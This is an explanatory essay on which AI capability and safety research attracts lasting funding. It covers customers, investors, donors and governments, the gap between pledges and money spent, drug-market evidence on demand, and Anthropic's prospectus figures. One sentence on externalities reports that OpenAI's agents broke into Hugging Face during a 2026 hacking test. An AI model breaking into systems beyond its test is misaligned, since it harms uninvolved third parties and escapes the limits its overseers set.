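# Forecasting which AI capabilities and safety research attract sustained funding

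## What sustained funding means and who provides it

Customers, investors, donors and governments pay for the staff, data and, above all, computing power (compute) that artificial intelligence (AI) research needs. Most of the money goes to capability research, which aims to help AI systems do more tasks, or do them better or more cheaply. A much smaller amount goes to safety research, which aims to reduce harm from AI systems. Funding counts as sustained when it continues through several budget cycles, as opposed to a single grant, investment round or announcement.

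Budget cycles vary in length by payer. A software subscriber may decide again every month, a start-up often goes back to its investors every year or two, and a finance ministry may set budgets for several years at once. Three renewals can therefore take three months for a subscriber or most of a decade for a government, so a claim that funding was sustained needs to include a length of time.

### Amount, topic and duration

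A funding forecast can be right about the amount of money but very wrong about how long it lasts. This would have happened to someone who predicted in the spring of 2022 that AI safety funding would jump that year. The FTX Future Fund, a foundation financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, opened in February 2022 and gave AI safety projects tens of millions of dollars within months. FTX went bankrupt that November, the fund closed, and many grantees had to return money.

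*A genealogy of AI safety*, a dataset of 323 documented events, 129 actors and 18 research directions between 2005 and June 2026, found that funding and research attention rarely line up, and that one tends to trail the other by years. If that is right, a surge of papers on interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model) is weak evidence about this year's grants for it. The surge could still be decent evidence about grants a few years out if papers usually come before funding, but the finding as stated doesn't show which comes first. The finding also depends on one person's choice of events.

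Duration is the hardest of the three to check because it takes several funding cycles to observe. Much of the large safety funding described below dates from 2025 and 2026, so there are hardly any outcomes yet for scoring forecasts.

### Why payment and value come apart

Economists have several terms for the gap between what research is worth and what anyone pays for it. *Willingness to pay* is the most a buyer would give for a good, while revenue includes only what the buyer actually pays. If a programmer would pay $200 a month for a coding assistant but gets it for $20, the developer records $20 in revenue and nobody records the other $180.

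*Appropriability* is the share of an innovation's value that its developer can capture as income. A company that keeps a better model on its own servers and charges for each use captures a fair amount. If the company finds a cheaper way to train models and rivals copy the method within months, the company captures much less. The rivals' savings are a *spillover*, which is value from research that reaches people or firms that did not pay for the research.

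An *externality* is a cost or benefit that falls on someone outside the transaction that causes it. In July 2026, during a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face bore the cost of the break-in although it had no part in the test.

A *public good* is something that many can use at once and from which non-payers cannot easily be excluded. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, investigated that breach. Once it published its findings, every other developer could learn from them for free, which makes them hard to sell. Redwood runs on a $36 million grant, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026). Its funder is Coefficient Giving (until recently Open Philanthropy), the largest donor to AI safety.

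### The four payers

Customers buy products that do a job now. *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (Axios, September 2026) reports one company's revenue from such customers, citing unnamed sources. *Who's really making money from the AI boom?* (Mint) gives a broader figure, the research firm Gartner's projection of $2.52 trillion in worldwide AI spending for 2026. Broader totals are harder to interpret because, as the same article describes, start-ups pay model developers, who pay cloud companies, who buy chips. A total that adds up every stage may therefore count one customer's dollar several times.

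Customers stop paying when a product is no longer worth its price, and many do not yet know whether AI is. According to The Tribune's *AI infrastructure investment seen surging to USD 769 bn in 2026* (2026), the consultancy McKinsey found that 89% of organisations regularly use AI in at least one part of the business, but only 37% report any gain in operating profit from it. Some current revenue presumably comes from trials that finance directors could end.

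Investors buy a share of future profits, so they can fund research years before anyone buys the result. McKinsey estimates 2026 investment in AI infrastructure and models at $769 billion, assuming that the second half of the year matches the first half's $384 billion. Other investment totals are far narrower. Our World in Data's *External funding for privately held AI companies* (2026) excludes companies' internal research budgets, capital spending, government money and every publicly traded firm, so it misses what the largest technology companies spend internally.

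Investors would stop funding mainly because of a lack of cash returns. Newcomer's *Anthropic’s Pending IPO Has Silicon Valley on the Edge of Its Seat* points out that many of the institutions behind the big venture funds have large gains on paper but have received little cash over the past decade. The largest funds also depend on a fairly small pool of such institutions.

Donors can fund public goods because they pay for outcomes that mostly benefit other people. The amounts listed in the *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026), a July 2026 digest of the main funders, add up to roughly $550 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion expected for 2026. Apart from the OpenAI Foundation, the large donors have been in the field for a long time, and the bulletin notes that AI's new prominence has so far brought in few new ones.

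Donors stop giving when their interests change or their wealth falls, and AI safety donors are less independent of AI investors than they look. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asked how likely the leading AI companies are to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter relayed an estimate of 10% from Claude, Anthropic's AI model, but would have guessed higher. Chen, who founded the grant platform Manifund, suspects that major safety donors such as Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz hold much of their wealth in AI. If so, a crash would reduce both investment in AI capabilities and donations to safety research at about the same time.

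Governments fund AI research for security, public services and in-house expertise, and they stop when a new administration or a budget review sets other priorities. According to the Mint column *The UK has already built the watchdog*, the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, received £240 million in 2025 and has an annual budget of about £66 million, while its American counterpart gets $10 million a year. At £66 million a year, £240 million would last about three and a half years, so it is probably a multi-year settlement rather than the institute's spending in 2025.

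| Payer | What it buys | What makes it stop | Recent order of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | A product that does a job now | The product is no longer worth its price, or a cheaper one matches it | About $70 billion a year to OpenAI alone (September 2026, Axios, unnamed sources) |
| Investors | A share of future profits | Cash fails to come back, or nobody will buy the shares | $769 billion for AI infrastructure and models in 2026 (McKinsey projection of September 2026, in The Tribune) |
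| Donors | Outcomes that mostly benefit others | Their fortunes fall or their interests move | About $1.8 billion expected for AI safety in 2026 (July 2026, sum of rows in the *AI safety funder bulletin*) |
| Governments | Security, public services, in-house expertise | A new administration or budget review has other priorities | £240 million for the UK's AI Security Institute (2025, Mint) |

The table gives only a sense of scale, because nearly all the customer and investor money in it goes to capabilities, while the donor and government money goes to safety.

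When one kind of funder is missing, others do not necessarily take its place. Forbes counts 539 billionaires in China, yet independent AI safety groups there have almost no money, according to ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Safety Money Problem*. A 2016 law puts charities under the leadership of the Communist Party, which makes independent organisations difficult to fund. Most of the work that survives is either led by the state or something companies can sell to clients as a safety service.

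### From a pledge to money spent

News reports often describe a pledge and a year's spending in the same terms. Money is *announced* when a funder states a sum in public, *committed* when the funder has bound itself to provide it or set a budget, *granted* when a named recipient has been awarded it, and *spent* when the recipient has paid for salaries or compute. Years can separate the announcement from the spending, and some of the money is never spent.

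The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, shows how much a funder's pledge, planned giving and announced grants can differ. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites the foundation's pledge of $25 billion. The foundation planned to give away $1 billion across all its causes in 2026, the nearest thing to a commitment that outsiders can see. At that rate, the pledge would take 25 years to pay out. By July 2026, the foundation had announced $130 million in grants, about 0.5% of the pledge.

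Only part of the money at each stage is for AI safety. The foundation's causes include life sciences, economic impact and community support, and what it calls AI resilience covers biosecurity and the effects of AI on young people as well as model safety. The *AI safety funder bulletin* gives a guess of $250 million for the foundation's AI safety funding in 2026. There is no public figure for how much of the granted money recipients have spent. Someone could therefore correctly describe the foundation's funding as $25 billion, $1 billion, $250 million or $130 million, depending on the stage.

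The value of a pledge made in shares changes with the share price. Anthropic's seven founders have promised 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the price of the company's stock market debut, and many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until next spring, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*.

Chuzeville (2026), in *AI safety philanthropic capital*, starts from an estimate by Nan Ransohoff, who works on public goods at the payments company Stripe, of roughly $370 billion in philanthropic assets that could support $37 billion to $100 billion of giving a year. Chuzeville then asks how much remains after accounting for whether the owners can sell, how fast they pay out, and which causes they choose. The choice of cause may well reduce the amount most. Observer's *How A.I.’s Most Powerful Backers Are Preparing for Its Consequences*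 (2026) describes, among other gifts, a $60 million experiment with unconditional cash payments and $200 million from the Gates Foundation and Anthropic for health and farming programmes that use Claude, neither of which is safety research.

### How the definition changes the total

The total in Stephen McAleese's overview of AI safety funding, which he updated in January 2025, is out of date, but the overview is still useful because it explains how he got his numbers. He counted research on risks from advanced AI, such as human extinction, and left out nearer-term concerns about bias, privacy, disinformation and effects on jobs. To estimate donors' giving, he added up grants from the main funds' public databases and subtracted Open Philanthropy's grants to one of the other funds. By his count, the three largest active funds gave about $80 million in 2023.

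Some of his smaller choices mattered a lot. His chart left out a $665 million cryptocurrency gift to the Future of Life Institute in 2021, which would have dwarfed everything else in it. It also recorded multi-year grants in the year they were awarded, so a five-year, $11 million grant to a Berkeley research centre appeared as a spike in 2021. His guess for universities was about $1 million a year, within a range of $220,000 to $64 million. The low end counts only academics connected with effective altruism, the movement that many of the donors come from, and the high end adds everyone else, which accounts for most of the almost 300-fold difference.

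AI companies did not publish their safety budgets, so McAleese estimated them from head-counts:

$$\text{safety spending} \approx \text{safety staff} \times \text{median salary} \times 2$$

The factor of two accounts for taxes, benefits, offices, travel and compute. He based it on the tax returns of two nonprofits, whose total expenses were 1.6 and 3.3 times their wages. For Anthropic, he assumed 10 to 40 safety staff at about $600,000 each, or roughly $15 million at the midpoint. He estimated a total of $32 million a year for Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Conjecture, a smaller firm, with a range of $19 million to $54 million.

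McAleese's estimate is weakest on compute. It multiplies salaries by two, using a small nonprofit's ratio of expenses to wages, which is a poor guide to spending at a company that owns vast numbers of chips. McAleese himself thought his figure was probably too low for this reason. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) models extra compute for safety research as coming from either customers or capability research, so the company gives up sales or research progress to provide it. Doubling salaries leaves out most of that loss, and the omission probably grows as safety experiments use larger models.

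The *AI safety funder bulletin* is the more recent count, and its footnotes make the method easy to check. Its total of about $550 million for 2025 is roughly seven times McAleese's $80 million for 2023, but not all of the difference is growth. The bulletin includes Longview Philanthropy, a donor adviser that McAleese did not list separately. Its $400 million figure for Coefficient Giving is the sum of public grants from two funds. This overstates AI safety funding because one of the funds covers global catastrophic risks in general, and understates it because some grants were not published. Nobody outside Coefficient Giving can tell which error is larger. The bulletin also counts some money twice, when one funder on the list gives to another, though the compiler thinks this does not change the overall picture.

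The projections for 2026 are less reliable. Longview's $350 million is twice the rise in its running total between the end of 2025 and June 2026. McKinsey's investment projection also doubles a half-year figure. Doubling is riskier for a donor adviser like Longview, because a single large gift in the spring would count twice.

Even one fund's total depends on how its grants are classified. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, Tallinn's main funding vehicle, recommended grants to 89 organisations in 2025. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) classifies about 86% of that funding as AI-related, based on the organisations' websites. The bulletin lists 89 grants for the same fund and year, apparently without excluding those unrelated to AI.

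Organisations that work on several problems are also hard to count. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research* (2026) describes an attempt, made for the safety research training programme MATS, to map every safety organisation's staff and spending. One fellowship scheme it mentions devotes perhaps 10% to 25% of its effort to AI, so including the whole scheme would inflate the total, but leaving it out would miss real work. Another organisation helps its funder, Coefficient Giving, to administer grants, so their budgets can overlap.

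Counting people avoids some of this, though people who work at several organisations can still be counted more than once. McAleese's later *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) found the equivalent of 500 full-time staff at 49 organisations doing non-technical work such as policy, with growth of around 30% a year, compared with 21% for technical researchers. On the bulletin's figures, donors' expected giving more than triples between 2025 and 2026, so a forecaster would see very different trends for the same field depending on whether they tracked money or staff.

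The term "AI safety" is also getting broader in some uses and narrower in others. Curi (2026), in *AI safety money floods into political races*, uses "AI safety money" for spending on elections. Bengio and colleagues dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts from the 2026 edition of their report, though the 2025 edition covered them. The same payments could therefore support a yes or a no to a question such as "Will AI safety funding exceed $2 billion in 2027?", unless the question specifies which funders, stage of payment and kinds of work count.

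## How customers' willingness to pay steers capability research

Customers rarely commission AI research, but they influence it because companies usually work first on the capabilities they expect people to pay most for. Economists call the theory of such choices *directed technical change*. In the standard version, which Daron Acemoglu published in 2002, two forces determine which technologies firms improve. Firms earn more per sale from a technology that produces something expensive, and they make more sales with a technology that many people can use. These forces often conflict, but both encourage AI companies to work on programming capabilities, because programmers are expensive and numerous.

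### How a firm compares research directions

Suppose an AI company is deciding whether to work on a new capability. It estimates how many buyers there would be ($N$) and how much each sale would be worth to everyone who benefits, including people other than the buyer ($v$). It can charge only for the share of that value that it can capture ($a$, its appropriability), so the price is $av$. Each sale also costs something to serve ($c$), mostly in compute. The research might fail, so the company multiplies its likely earnings by the chance of success ($q$), and it has to pay for the research ($K$) either way:

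$$\text{expected profit} = q \times N \times (av - c) - K$$

Income that would arrive years later counts for less, because the company could have earned a return on its money in the meantime.

A hypothetical company could build either a tool that moves businesses' old software to modern systems or a tool that finds errors in published medical studies. Journals and universities would buy the second tool, but most of the benefit would go to patients whose doctors stop prescribing treatments that don't work.

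| | Software migration | Medical study checker |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers ($N$) | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| Value of each sale to everyone ($v$) | $2,000 | $500,000 |
| Share captured ($a$) | 50% | 5% |
| Price ($av$) | $1,000 | $25,000 |
| Cost of serving each buyer ($c$) | $200 | $1,000 |
| Chance of success ($q$) | 60% | 60% |
| Research cost ($K$) | $200 million | $200 million |
| Expected profit | $280 million | −$56 million |
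| Expected net value to society | $880 million | About $2.8 billion |

The study checker is worth about three times as much to society as software migration, but it loses money. The company would break even on it by capturing about 7% of its value instead of 5%. If the company had enough staff and chips for only one of the two projects, 7% wouldn't be enough to get the checker built, because the company would need to capture about 16% to match the profit on software migration. Anthropic has described a real shortage of this kind, telling investors that its customers have consistently wanted more compute than it had, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026).

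Every term in the formula is an expectation, so a company may rationally fund something that earns nothing today. It may also misjudge the size of the market. Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus* reports that Anthropic effectively suggested a $40 trillion opportunity by estimating the value of the world's knowledge work in 2025. That figure is closer to $N \times v$ than to revenue. Anthropic would earn $400 billion a year if it captured 1% of that value, but nobody knows whether 1% is too high or too low.

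### Evidence from medicine

Showing that demand causes research is difficult because good research also creates demand. Economists therefore look for market changes unrelated to the science, and the best examples come from medicine.

In *Market Size in Innovation*, Acemoglu and Linn (2004) used the ageing of the American population to study how market size affects the development of new drugs. They worked out which age groups used each of 33 categories of drug, then calculated how each category's potential market changed between 1970 and 2000 as those groups changed in size and income. When the baby boomers reached middle age, for example, the market for drugs that middle-aged people take grew, regardless of scientific progress. They then compared these changes with the number of new drugs that regulators approved in each category.

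Acemoglu and Linn found that a 1% larger potential market led to about 4% more new non-generic drugs. Their January 2004 draft gave an estimate of about 5%. Healthcare Economist's *How reimbursement affects innovation* (2017) quotes a figure of 6% for all new drugs from the published paper. Much of that response came from generics, which copy existing drugs.

The direction of this effect is much more certain than its size. In *Market Size and Pharmaceutical Innovation*, Dubois, de Mouzon and colleagues (2015) used newer data and different methods to estimate that a 1% larger market leads to only about 0.23% more new drugs. That is about a seventeenth of Acemoglu and Linn's figure, so a forecaster could not apply a multiplier from this literature to AI, even if AI worked just like medicine.

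Amy Finkelstein's *Static and Dynamic Effects of Health Policy* (2004) examined three American policies that made particular vaccines more profitable. In 1986 the government set up a fund that protected makers of some childhood vaccines from lawsuits, in 1991 it recommended hepatitis B vaccination for all infants, and in 1993 Medicare, the public insurance for older people, began to cover flu vaccination. Finkelstein compared the diseases these policies affected with similar diseases they did not affect. The policies were associated with a 2.5-fold increase in clinical trials of new vaccines for the affected diseases. She estimated that each permanent $1 increase in expected annual revenue led firms to spend about 6 cents more a year on research. But she found no clear increase in earlier-stage research, so the firms may mostly have been developing ideas they already had.

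Budish, Roin and Williams (2015), in *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?*, found fewer drug trials for cancers that patients survive for longer. Trials for these cancers take longer because researchers have to wait to see whether the drug extends life. Firms usually patent a drug before they test it, so a longer trial leaves fewer years of sales under patent. The pattern was stronger in privately funded trials than in publicly funded ones, and it disappeared for blood cancers, where regulators accept early signs such as blood counts in place of survival. They estimated that American patients diagnosed in 2003 alone lost about 890,000 years of life because of the delay.

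Like drug companies, AI firms probably move research towards larger markets and quicker payoffs, but AI differs from drug development in several ways. A drug for arthritis does nothing for flu, but training a model to write software may also make it better at law or biology, so a capability with few buyers can be a by-product of one with many. AI developers also rely more on secrecy and speed than on patents. The closest equivalent to a generic drug is probably a rival's similar product, which can appear within months.

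Price cuts also affect research incentives differently for AI than for drugs. Marginal Revolution's *Price Regulation of Pharmaceuticals* (2004) applied Acemoglu and Linn's result to price cuts, on the reasoning that a lower price reduces the reward for research much as a smaller market does. That makes sense for drugs, since few people take more heart medicine because it got cheaper. But a cheaper AI model can attract enough new use to make up for the lower price.

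Quick feedback matters for AI research, although the patent expiry that mattered in the cancer study matters little here. A computer can check within minutes whether a program passes its tests, while a company may wait a year to learn whether an AI system's business plan was good. This makes coding research cheaper and more likely to succeed, regardless of how much customers want it.

### What Anthropic's accounts show

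The best public data on who pays for AI capabilities come from Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October before its stock market debut. The debut raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

Anthropic's revenue rose from $41 million in 2023 to $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026). Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026), which covers the amended filing of 2 November, puts revenue for the first nine months of 2026 at $33.24 billion.

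Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile by a private research firm, attributes 74% of the company's revenue to customers that paid at least $100,000 over the previous 12 months, and the rest to about 40 million smaller customers. The number of these large customers rose from about 950 to 11,900 in a year. If customers' money steers Anthropic's research, these large customers have most of the influence. The five largest provided about a quarter of revenue, though their share has been falling.

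Anthropic also reported net revenue retention of about 900%. The Indian Express (2026) explains that a group of customers who spent $100 a year earlier would now spend about $900, even after some cut back or left. Anthropic's total revenue grew about 13-fold over 12 months. If both figures cover the same customers and months, roughly 70% of current revenue comes from customers it had a year ago. So Anthropic grew mainly because existing customers found more work for Claude, and the company can presumably see what that work is.

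High retention over a single year is still weak evidence that the money will last. Customers who pay by usage provided 79% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and many of them can cut their bills by using Claude less. Sacra reports that at the end of September customers had contracted for $13.8 billion of revenue that Anthropic had not yet recognised. That is less than Anthropic earned in the third quarter alone ($16.96 billion).

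Growth has already slowed, from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) suggests that demand for Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, and its other products could be close to saturation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the slowdown to a period when Anthropic's models were weaker relative to competitors' and a possible seasonal dip, and expects growth to pick up again. If existing customers have nearly all the coding help they want, Anthropic should put more effort into other kinds of work, but if they left for better models, it should try to win them back with a better coding model.

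### Coding as a test case

Anthropic's early focus on coding seems to clearly support the theory. The company launched Claude Code in February 2025. Anthropic (2025) reported that its run-rate revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) grew from about $1 billion at the start of that year to over $5 billion by August. The investment firm InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude* puts the run rate for Claude Code alone at $1 billion in November 2025 and $2.5 billion the following February. OpenAI released two coding products within about three months of Claude Code's launch. The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* (2026) attributes Anthropic's later growth to businesses' demand for coding and, more recently, for its Mythos cybersecurity model.

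It is hard to isolate the effect of customer demand with this test because nearly every term in the formula favours coding. Many businesses want it and pay well for it, automatic tests make the research cheaper and more likely to succeed, and AI companies can use the results themselves. The baby boom enlarged the market for middle-aged people's drugs at random, but no similar event enlarged Anthropic's coding market. Anthropic might have concentrated on coding even with half as many customers for it.

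Science is a more informative case because research there has come before significant revenue. Sacra describes an internal life-sciences laboratory and a trial version of a workbench for scientists, but says that Anthropic has not established a significant, separately disclosed revenue stream from scientific research. This is evidence against the simple theory that research follows current sales. It is consistent with the theory that research follows expected sales, but so is almost any project that a company hopes to sell one day. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit, so it could be doing some of this work for reasons other than money.

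OpenAI's product cuts also provide some evidence. In late 2025, after Google released a strong model, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman declared a "code red". Asianet Newsable's *Why Anthropic’s IPO Might Just Be Juicier Than OpenAI’s* (2025) reports that the company paused work on advertising, shopping tools, health agents and its Pulse assistant so that staff could make ChatGPT faster, more reliable and more personalised. Advertising and shopping were ways to earn more from existing users. OpenAI apparently thought keeping those users was more urgent, which makes sense if it cared more about future revenue than this year's.

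The code red pause on advertising was a poor guide to what OpenAI would fund later, though. Within months, Sacra notes, OpenAI was testing adverts in ChatGPT's free and cheapest paid versions.

Spending on training environments would be a more direct measure of AI companies' research priorities than product announcements. A training environment is a simulated workplace, such as a copy of an accounting program, in which a model practises tasks and receives automatic scores. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on these environments over the following year. AI companies do not publish a breakdown by type of task, so outsiders can't compare spending on coding environments with spending on legal or medical ones. Such a breakdown would probably be the most useful data for forecasting which capabilities improve next.

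### Measuring willingness to pay

Revenue is the easiest measure to find, but it leaves out what customers would have paid above the price and the customers a company had too little compute to serve.

Revenue can exaggerate demand as well. Benedict Evans' *31 June 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic calculates its run rate by multiplying its revenue from the previous 28 days by 13, so a good month is counted as if it will repeat all year. Sacra estimates a run rate of $80 billion at the end of October, while Anthropic's actual revenue over the 12 months to September was about $35 billion. Run rates are also hard to compare between companies. Evans points out that Anthropic gave its run rate before subtracting payments to the partners that run its models, while OpenAI gave its own after subtracting them.

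Some revenue also comes from uses that the seller forbids. Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers it later found were breaking its rules. These customers were willing to pay, but Anthropic presumably doesn't want to direct research towards serving them.

A seller can come closer to measuring the full range of willingness to pay with a price experiment, offering different prices to randomly chosen customers and counting how many buy, or how much they use. But AI companies have little reason to publish the results, and a short experiment would miss the response of customers who take months to rebuild their software around a cheaper model.

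Anthropic's price cuts are weak evidence of how customers respond to price. The company estimates that the cuts lowered revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, or about 3.5% of third-quarter revenue. Nobody outside the company can tell how much extra use the lower prices attracted, because Anthropic and its competitors also changed their models at the same time.

Surveys can ask about things that have no price yet, but respondents don't have to spend money to back up their answers. The answers also depend on who is asking. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, from a company that builds on several AI developers' models, cites a survey from an investor in Anthropic that put Anthropic's share of the coding category at 54%. The figure could still be right, but the investor's stake is a reason to find a second source before relying on it.

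Surveys are more useful for finding out whether customers got what they paid for. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reports that 40% of the nearly 1,000 companies surveyed by the consultancy Bain had cost savings from AI of less than 10%. As with McKinsey's figures on profits, some of the current spending may be on trials. The Bain figure probably understates the benefits, because a company that used AI to produce more or better work at the same cost would report no savings.

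*Consumer surplus* is the difference between what buyers are willing to pay for something and what they actually pay. Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson (2025) estimated it for generative AI by asking Americans how much money they would need to go without the technology for a month. They arrived at $97 billion for 2024, many times what Americans paid for it. People tend to ask for more to give something up than they would pay to get it, so this method probably overestimates the surplus. The estimate also excludes harm to anyone else.

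Even an accurate measure of surplus would be a bad guide to what companies research. A developer earns nothing from value it can't charge for, which is why the study checker lost in the invented example. The size of the surplus matters for forecasting mainly if the developer might capture more of it, for instance through advertising or higher prices for heavy users.

### Research that no customer buys

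One large exception to customer-driven research is the tools AI companies build to automate their own research, which no outside customer pays for directly. Tom's Hardware estimates from Anthropic's S-1 that the company spent at most 27% of its $8.95 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 on serving paying customers. At least $5.93 billion, or 66%, went to training, research and running Claude inside the company. Training a model that customers will later use is ordinary product development, so only part of that spending went toward automating research, and Anthropic doesn't disclose how much.

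The formula can include internal use with one more term, where $B$ is the value of a capability to the company's own later research:

$$\text{expected profit} = q \times \big[N \times (av - c) + B\big] - K$$

$B$ can be very large even when $N$ is zero. A tool that let Anthropic do the same training, research and internal work with 10% less compute would have saved the company about $590 million in those six months, about as much as it says it lost to price cuts. Anthropic would also keep nearly all of this value, at least until rivals copied the tool, whereas it has to share a product's value with buyers.

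Mowshowitz interprets the S-1 to mean that Anthropic's core business plan is "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. Claude was already writing more than 90% of contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026, according to Financial Express. Its share of the research may be lower, since people may still choose the experiments and judge the results.

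Over a long enough period this isn't an exception, because Anthropic wants better research in order to sell better models. In the meantime, though, customers have much less influence over what the company does. They can stop buying a coding tool that doesn't work, but they can't tell whether an internal research assistant justifies the compute it uses. They will only find out indirectly, when the next model is or isn't better than a competitor's.

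Anthropic both sells Claude's coding ability and uses it in its own laboratory, so it is especially hard to tell which motive drives investment in coding. The motives might be easier to separate in chip design. Sacra cites a report by The Information that Anthropic's 15-person chip team uses Claude for engineering and design, and Anthropic has not announced a chip-design product. If the company spent heavily on improving Claude's chip design without planning to sell that capability, a forecast based on customer revenue would miss the investment.

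Anthropic's third quarter also shows how far spending can depart from what customers currently pay. As revenue growth slowed, its compute and infrastructure expenses reached $9.86 billion, more than in the first half of the year. Sacra doesn't say how much of this went to serving customers and how much to research. Some of the increase probably went to serving customers, since Anthropic buys expensive short-term compute when demand exceeds its contracted supply.

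## How investors fund capabilities ahead of revenue

Investors fund AI companies' research long before customers pay for the results. Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on compute in 2025 and earned about $4.6 billion in revenue, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei’s $518 Billion Bet Gives AI’s Infrastructure Leaders the Upper Hand* (2026). That is about $1.60 of compute for every dollar of revenue. Investors accepted this because they expected revenue to grow much faster than costs.

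### How future revenue pays for compute now

The simplest way to raise money against future revenue is to sell equity, because the company never has to repay its shareholders. Lenders expect repayment and earn nothing extra if the company does very well, so they care more about whether it will survive than how big it could get.

A cloud company can also buy shares in an AI developer with cloud credits, which the developer can spend only on that company's computers. Semafor reported in 2023 that a significant part of Microsoft's $10 billion investment in OpenAI was in cloud credits. Credits can't pay salaries, so they favour research that needs a lot of compute over research that needs a lot of people.

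Long compute contracts now involve the largest sums. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes one that depends on revenue Anthropic had not yet earned. In November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion, Anthropic announced that it would invest $50 billion in infrastructure. It later agreed to lease more than a gigawatt of Google's AI chips, called TPUs, for five years. Investors committed to lend $34.5 billion to a new company that buys the chips and will repay the loans from Anthropic's lease payments. Broadcom, which helps design TPUs, promised to cover part of the losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stopped paying.

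The interest rates give some idea of how much lenders trust that revenue. Most of the debt that Broadcom supports pays 5.75%, while the $4.5 billion without its support pays 8.5%. Broadcom's support explains only part of the gap, because the lenders without it are also repaid last.

### The break-even condition

An investment breaks even if the profit it brings in later, discounted for the wait, is worth at least as much as the money spent today:

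$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{m \times R_0 \times (1+g)^t}{(1+r)^t} \geq I$$

Here $I$ is the amount invested today, $R_0$ is current yearly revenue and $g$ is its yearly growth. The margin $m$ is the share of revenue left after the costs of serving and finding customers. Investors require a yearly return of $r$, and the investment stays useful for $T$ years.

Suppose a company has revenue of $20 billion a year and spends $100 billion on chips and research, without which it would have nothing to sell. Its investors require a return of 10% a year. The chips last six years, the useful life Google gives for its servers in an earnings call quoted in *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). The table shows the present value of the company's profits over those six years.

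| Yearly growth | 30% margin | 40% margin | 50% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $49 billion | $66 billion | $82 billion |
| 30% | $67 billion | $90 billion | $112 billion |
| 40% | $91 billion | $121 billion | $152 billion |

If growth and margin are both 40%, investors gain $21 billion. If either is ten percentage points lower, they lose about $10 billion. At a 40% margin, the company needs to grow about 34% a year for six years to break even.

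Half of the $121 billion comes from the fifth and sixth years. If better chips made these worthless after four years, investors would get back only about $61 billion, even if they were right about growth and margin.

A similar calculation shows roughly what Anthropic's investors are counting on. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest compute deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers have delivered everything. In the first half of 2026, compute cost 55% of revenue. To keep that ratio, Anthropic would need about $187 billion in revenue a year, or 2.8 times its third-quarter pace. Reaching that level would take under nine months if revenue kept growing by 47% a quarter, but more than two and a half years at 10%.

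### Spending and commitments in 2026

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect their 2026 capital spending to total $720 billion to $740 billion, by Fitzgerald's count, up from about $640 billion in their January guidance. This total is a poor measure of research funding. It covers buildings and equipment but not researchers' salaries, and much of the equipment also serves customers. Some of the spending has little to do with AI. For example, Amazon's cloud business accounted for about $51 billion of the company's $79 billion in capital spending in the third quarter.

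These companies used to pay for such projects from their profits. In their most recent quarter, the same four and Oracle together spent $31.8 billion more on property and equipment than their operations generated, according to PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026). Only Microsoft covered its spending from operating cash. Some of the borrowing doesn't appear on the companies' balance sheets. *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026), from the Bank for International Settlements, describes "shadow borrowing", in which separate companies borrow to build a data centre and repay the loan with rent from a technology company.

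Anthropic's compute commitments overlap with this capital spending, since Amazon and Google buy equipment and then rent it to Anthropic. Adding the two would count some chips twice. Press totals for the commitments differ a lot, mainly because they include different contracts.

| Total | Where it comes from | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $518 billion | Confidential draft prospectus, reported by Reuters in September | Deals with six partners, including up to $84.5 billion that Anthropic could largely cancel |
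| $782 billion to $807 billion | Tom's Hardware's sum of deals named in the October prospectus | Nine arrangements, including an estimated $125 billion to $150 billion for TPUs that suppliers would deliver from 2028 to 2031 |
| $895 billion | Anthropic's own total in its November filing | Purchase commitments and leases running to 2045, without the TPUs for 2028 to 2031 or a deal with the chipmaker AMD |

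About 80% of the $518 billion was non-cancelable or payable regardless of use, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* (2026). The newest figure, $895 billion, leaves out the AMD deal and the later TPUs because neither has a fixed dollar commitment, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026). Without those two items, Tom's Hardware's sum would be about $637 billion. If the $895 billion includes everything else in that sum, about $258 billion of it comes from contracts the press had not counted. Long data-centre leases are a likely explanation, because none of the nine named arrangements runs past 2036.

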